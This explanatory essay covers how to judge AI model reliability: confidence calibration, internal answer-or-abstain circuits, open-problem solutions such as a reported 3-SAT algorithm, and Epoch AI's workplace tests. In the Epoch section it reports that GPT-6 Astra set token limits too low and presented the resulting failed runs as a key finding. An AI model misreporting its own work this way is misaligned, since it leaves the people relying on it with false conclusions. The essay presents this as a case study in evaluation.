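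A chatbot can give a long run of right answers and still make occasional errors. If it has a 2% chance of a wrong answer each day, independently of other days, it has a 0.98⁷⁰ ≈ 24% chance of getting through 70 days without a mistake. Google DeepMind built a test for this kind of unreliability, Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). The best model scored 92.4%.

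### Stated confidence

A chatbot can express confidence in words, such as "I'm sure", or as a number. The words strongly affect readers. Aalborg University's *Do you trust the chatbot* describes an experiment in which 24 people received answers in four styles, confident or uncertain and with or without "I". They found the confident answers more credible, although some became sceptical when the wording seemed too confident. A developer can change such wording without making the answers more accurate, so it is poor evidence that an answer is correct until someone has compared it with how often the answers are right.

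A number is easier to check. The evaluator asks the model for an answer and the probability that it is right, does this for many questions with known answers, and groups the results. Suppose 200 historical questions give the following:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95–100% | 100 | 82 | 82% |
| 70–94% | 60 | 39 | 65% |
| Below 70% | 40 | 14 | 35% |

If the model then answers a new historical question with 97% confidence, the user should put its chance of being right at about 82%, plus or minus roughly 8 points. The model is overconfident, but its confidence scores are still useful because the answers with higher scores are more likely to be right.

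In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also got encouraging results when they had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. But models trained to predict whether they would know an answer were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task, so an evaluator can't assume that a calibration table for history questions will work for medicine.

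In Farquhar and colleagues' comparison, the propose-and-estimate method had an average AUROC of 0.70, well below that of semantic entropy. In Zong and colleagues' PopQA experiment, filtering by stated confidence also let many false answers through, so a user should still check the answers that remain.

The typical failure is a false answer with high stated confidence. The model generates the confidence number in the same way as the answer, so a misleading association can affect both.

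### A default refusal and familiar names

Researchers with access to a model's parameters can look inside it for signs that it lacks the knowledge to answer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. It maps how features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, influence each other.

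One group of features, which the researchers labelled "can't answer", is active by default when a user asks the model a question. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the default. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the default was suppressed in this way and the model answered "basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the default remained active and the model declined to answer. The researchers then artificially changed the activity of these features during the question about Batkin, and the model answered that he played chess. This is good evidence that the features help control whether the model answers, and do not merely accompany that decision.

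The same mechanism can produce a hallucination. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. They attribute this to the familiar name suppressing the refusal even though the model could not recall one of his papers. The analysis covers one model and a small number of prompts, and the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

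### The commit-abstain study

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for a similar mechanism in ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They used 1,000 questions from each of three collections that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions in KUQ have no definitive answer. Those in SQuAD 2.0 come with a text that does not contain the answer, and those in MuSiQue lack one of the necessary documents.

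Just before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Some tokens begin a phrase such as "I don't know", and Nguyen and colleagues treated all others as the beginning of an answer. They defined

commit-abstain margin = highest logit of an answering token − highest logit of an abstaining token.

A margin of zero or more means the model leans towards answering. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which made the leading answering token e^3.25 ≈ 26 times as probable as the leading abstaining token. The sign of the margin matched whether the models went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

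Unanswerable questions usually had lower margins than answerable ones, but the margin was still zero or higher for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 9B to 41% for Gemma 4B.

To find the parts of the network responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and every MLP sublayer, the two kinds of component in a transformer layer. They trained the gates to raise the margin for answerable questions and lower it for unanswerable ones, then applied pressure to open all the gates and, separately, to close them all. The components whose gates resisted this pressure made up the "commit-abstain circuit", about 5% of the components in a typical model. Components that promote answering tend to come in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining. The researchers conclude that the signal to abstain often comes too late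 and is too weak to reverse the decision.

They tested this by making the output of each group up to three times as strong:

| Intervention | Answers to unanswerable questions | Abstentions on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Stronger abstaining components | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Stronger answering components | 41.8% | 21.0% |

The components clearly affect the decision, but the two error rates add up to between 61 and 63 points in every row. The interventions therefore made the models more or less cautious without making them better at recognising which questions they could answer. With much stronger amplification, the answering components almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but the abstaining components never eliminated answers to unanswerable questions.

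Removing the abstaining components made the models answer more often, as expected, but so did removing the answering components. The second removal also made the models' margins much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. The labels may partly explain this mixed result, because the gating method sorts components by how differently they act on the two types of question, not by whether they push towards an answer overall.

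### Comparing the detectors

The activity of the circuit was more useful as a source of information. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on it to predict whether a question was answerable, and compared it with other methods. The table averages their results over the ten models:

| Method | What it uses | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSIDE | Variation in internal states across sampled answers | 0.51 | 56% |
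| Semantic entropy | Variation in meaning across sampled answers | 0.53 | 55% |
| Multi-LLM | Agreement between different models | 0.67 | 67% |
| HaloScope | Classifier trained on internal states | 0.71 | 67% |
| Control classifier | Randomly chosen components outside the circuit | 0.76 | 69% |
| Commit-abstain margin | The model's own preference | 0.78 | 69% |
| HaMI | Classifier trained on internal states at selected tokens | 0.84 | 79% |
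| Circuit classifier | Components in the commit-abstain circuit | 0.86 | 81% |

The circuit classifier also reduced unnecessary abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. HaMI performed nearly as well and had the higher AUROC for two of the ten models, so the circuit is not the only useful source of evidence.

Semantic entropy did hardly better than chance here, although it averaged 0.79 in the 2024 paper. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it could separate right answers from wrong ones, while Nguyen and colleagues tested whether it could separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A model that replies "Nobody knows" ten times has an entropy of zero, just like a model that gives the right answer ten times. The models abstained on most of the unanswerable questions, so this probably explains much of the poor result. The result is no reason to stop using semantic entropy on ordinary factual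 answers.

The best two methods also had the advantage of being trained on labelled questions from the same collections as the test questions. The circuit classifier was 12.2 points more accurate than the margin on the collections it was trained on, but only 6.9 points more accurate on two others, HotpotQA and SelfAware. Its accuracy was 86–95% on HotpotQA and 73–80% on SelfAware.

### Knowledge or mere familiarity

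Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, and most questions about an obscure person's birthday are answerable. Somebody knows the chemist's date of birth, so nothing about the question marks it as unanswerable. The model would have to detect that it had not stored the date, and the circuit classifier's 81% does not measure how well internal signals can be used to detect that.

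The Karpathy example suggests that recognising a name is a poor substitute for recalling the requested fact. Suppose an evaluator asks a model for facts about 200 people. The model recognises 120 of the names. It can recall the requested fact for 90 of those 120 people and for none of the other 80. If it answers when it recognises the name and declines otherwise, it avoids 80 errors but still makes 30.

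Name recognition would then detect knowledge with an AUROC of 0.86 over all 200 people, as high as the best result in the table. Among the 120 people with familiar names, its AUROC would be 0.5, because the model recognises all of them equally. This model would give wrong answers only about those 120 people, so an evaluator should test an internal signal separately on familiar names. Strong associations can make such signals even less reliable, as Wang and colleagues found with surnames and birthplaces.

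## What success on unsolved problems and unpublished work shows

A model that solves a previously unsolved problem cannot have recalled the solution from its training data, because no text contained it. Solving such a problem is therefore better evidence of inference than a correct answer on any benchmark with a published key.

The evaluator must first check that the problem really was unsolved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Live in the Future (2026) recounts that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, pointed out within days that the model had only found solutions in published papers. A problem can stay listed as open because nobody has connected it with the paper that solved it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, about how many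 pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, and Bloom signed the companion paper.

Even a genuine solution doesn't show how the model found it. The model may have combined methods from published papers, or a person may have steered it towards the right approach. It may also have failed at many other problems that nobody reported.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), on which computer scientists had based many other results. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. The formula is a series of clauses that must all hold, each with three alternatives. For example, "(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)" is true if a and c are both true.

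With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Cleverer algorithms need fewer steps, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that there is a limit. According to ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs

at least 2^(cn) steps

on the hardest formulas. Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For a formula with m clauses, it is

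(n + m)^O(1) × 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))),

where each O hides a constant. The first factor grows too slowly to matter here. Dividing the exponent of the second by n leaves log log n / √(log n), apart from the constant. With logarithms to base 2, this ratio is 1 for n = 2¹⁶, 0.5 for n = 2²⁵⁶ and about 0.06 for n = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. It keeps falling towards zero, so whatever c is, the algorithm eventually needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps. ETH is therefore false, and so is a stronger version of the hypothesis that implies it.

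Recall would have been little help here, because so many papers took ETH as their starting point. A model that merely followed the literature would have been more likely to assume the hypothesis than to refute it.

OpenAI also published a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute ETH. Szeider found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the formal theorem matches the intended one. Anthropic's separate proof has a Lean version too. The computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs.

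The two companies' accounts of human involvement differ in detail. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million output tokens. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. "No human input" presumably refers to the search for the algorithm, since somebody must have set up the task.

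OpenAI said that most of the results in an earlier release, on 6 October, came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The refutation came out almost three weeks later, so that description may not apply to it. OpenAI announced the refutation in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, where it calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study them. Those experts became involved after the discovery. Lean can check a proof but not how a model found it, so outsiders have to rely on the companies' accounts of how the models were used.

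The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculated that it tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will ever beat the standard method in today's 3-SAT programs.

### Counting the failures

For the release of 6 October, OpenAI published the number of attempts as well as the successes. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 research problems and that the company released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 sets of related results. OpenAI warned that some might contain errors. From the breakdown by Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, one can calculate three different success rates:

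| What counts as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution, according to OpenAI | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The last figure is a minimum, because OpenAI planned to add more Lean proofs. Four days after the release, 14 of the proofs had needed repairs, OpenAI had withdrawn three, and nobody had confirmed that the formal theorems matched the original problems.

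A model can have an extraordinary capability despite a low success rate. Fortnow (2026) writes in *Open No More* that the model solved less than 10% of the problems, but that if the proofs hold up, theoretical computer science advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

The rate depends on the choice of problems. Leech and colleagues mention a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, so 9.3% is a poor guide to how the model would do on another list. In the 3,600 or so failed attempts, the model may have admitted that it was stuck or produced convincing but false proofs, so the remaining 90.7% is not a hallucination rate. A mathematician who wants to use the model needs to know how often it does each.

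The success rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. Anthropic reports that a research version of Claude found a new bound related to the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. In the first session, the model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, then told it to try again, and it succeeded after a day and a half of coordinating about 60 copies of itself. That is one success in two sessions, or less than one per 650 ideas. Sumner left the mathematical choices to the model, but without his second prompt it might have stopped without a result.

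If a company announces a success without the number of attempts, nobody can calculate a rate. For N independent attempts that each succeed with probability p,

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success in 3,000. A single announced proof could come from such a model or from one that nearly always succeeds. The proof shows that the model can do the task, but not that its next answer is likely to be right.

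### The cost of checking

A model that is right once in 1,000 attempts can still be useful if checking is cheap. Take a problem whose solution is worth $10,000, and a model that costs $1 per attempt. On average,

net gain = $10,000 − 1,000 × ($1 + cost of checking one attempt).

| Check | Cost per check | Total cost of 1,000 attempts | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic proof checker | $0.10 | $1,100 | $8,900 |
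| Expert, two hours at $100 an hour | $200 | $201,000 | −$191,000 |

The expert would spend 2,000 hours, about a working year, reading 999 wrong answers to find the right one. At these prices, checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than $9 per attempt.

The check also has to be very accurate. If it never rejects a right answer but accepts 1% of the wrong ones, about ten false solutions pass along with the real one, so an accepted solution has about a 1 in 11 chance of being right. A Lean proof of the intended theorem avoids this problem.

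OpenAI's actual success rate was much higher, so its costs were moderate. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost about as much as a successful one, each of the 372 results cost between $1,100 and $11,000, not counting the cost of checking it.

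### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Most work has no equivalent of a proof checker, so Epoch AI has people grade models on tasks that its staff do regularly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, from October. The tasks included designing graphics, planning research projects and running pilot experiments. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would.

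For each task, a rubric lists what Epoch would expect from an employee, and the score is the share of those items that the model's work meets. Only a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score in October, at 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

A second round in November included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled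 to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

A model that meets 65% of rubric items on average can complete far fewer than 65% of the tasks in full. If a rubric has ten independent items and the model has a 65% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 82%, Fable 5.2's average, it will meet all ten about 14% of the time.

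One mistake from the October round shows why an expert needs to check such work. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who read only the conclusion would have seen a plausible result with a precise percentage.

The October round of the test had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% margin of error on the average difference is about 13 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin is about 20, so a 17-point lead could be due to chance.

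The tasks also come from a single organisation, and other employers may have different standards. Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered. For example, it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This selection partly explains why no model passed any task.

Another test of professional work puts the same models in a different order. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, worked with 14 partners to create 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but describes it as bad at software engineering, so an overall ranking is of little use to somebody who needs only one skill.

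### Private codebases

Researchers can also test models on companies' private code, which was probably not in their training data. For its programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, Scale AI obtained private code from 18 start-ups and ran the tests itself. In its 2025 results, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each solved about 23% of the 731 public tasks, but about 15% and 18%, respectively, of 276 private tasks.

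The margin of error on each drop is about 5 points, so GPT-5's drop is probably real, while Claude Opus 4.1's could be due to chance. The private tasks may also have been harder, since they come from different projects, and outsiders cannot inspect them to check. Both models are now old, so the percentages don't show what current models can do. But both models solved some tasks in code they had almost certainly never seen, and recall of published solutions cannot explain those successes.

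### Retrieval or generalisation

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues that language models perform approximate retrieval, meaning that they reconstruct something similar to the many texts they have learned from rather than looking up an exact copy. On this view, the result can look like reasoning because the people who wrote those texts were reasoning. Part of his evidence is that GPT-4 solved some puzzles about stacking blocks but did far worse when researchers replaced the names of the objects and actions with unrelated words and kept the logic the same.

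Other evidence also fits Kambhampati's account. Training data often contains close equivalents of test questions, models tend to do worse on altered versions of familiar tasks, and Epoch's research tasks involved reusing existing ideas.

Even the solutions to open problems build on earlier work. Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT lists 92 references, on subjects including computational complexity and octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved that a certain probability in quantum information theory shrinks at least at a polynomial rate, but left open whether it shrinks exponentially. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he writes that OpenAI's proof of exponential shrinkage starts where his paper stopped but goes beyond the limits of his own strategy. He had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem a month earlier without much progress.

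Mathematicians also work mostly with known methods. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026), Bill Gasarch suspects that 99% of theorems use mathematics that somebody already knew. If recombining known methods doesn't count as reasoning, very little human mathematics does either. Generalisation requires new inputs, but the learned patterns need not be new, so a model that combines known methods into a correct proof of an open problem has generalised.

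Much of the disagreement is therefore about how broadly to use the word "retrieval". If retrieval includes choosing methods from different fields and combining them into a proof that nobody had written, then it can produce generalisation. If it only means adapting the nearest published solution, then the refutation of ETH is strong evidence that models can do more than retrieve. Neither definition implies that models are reliable, so Kambhampati's advice to pair them with external checkers is good even if he is wrong about how models work.

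A proof that used a fundamentally new method would be harder to explain as recombination. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Fortnow believes that only new techniques will settle it, and that AI won't come up with them on its own. But in 2022 he wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs, and he now admits he failed to imagine models finding the proofs themselves within five years.
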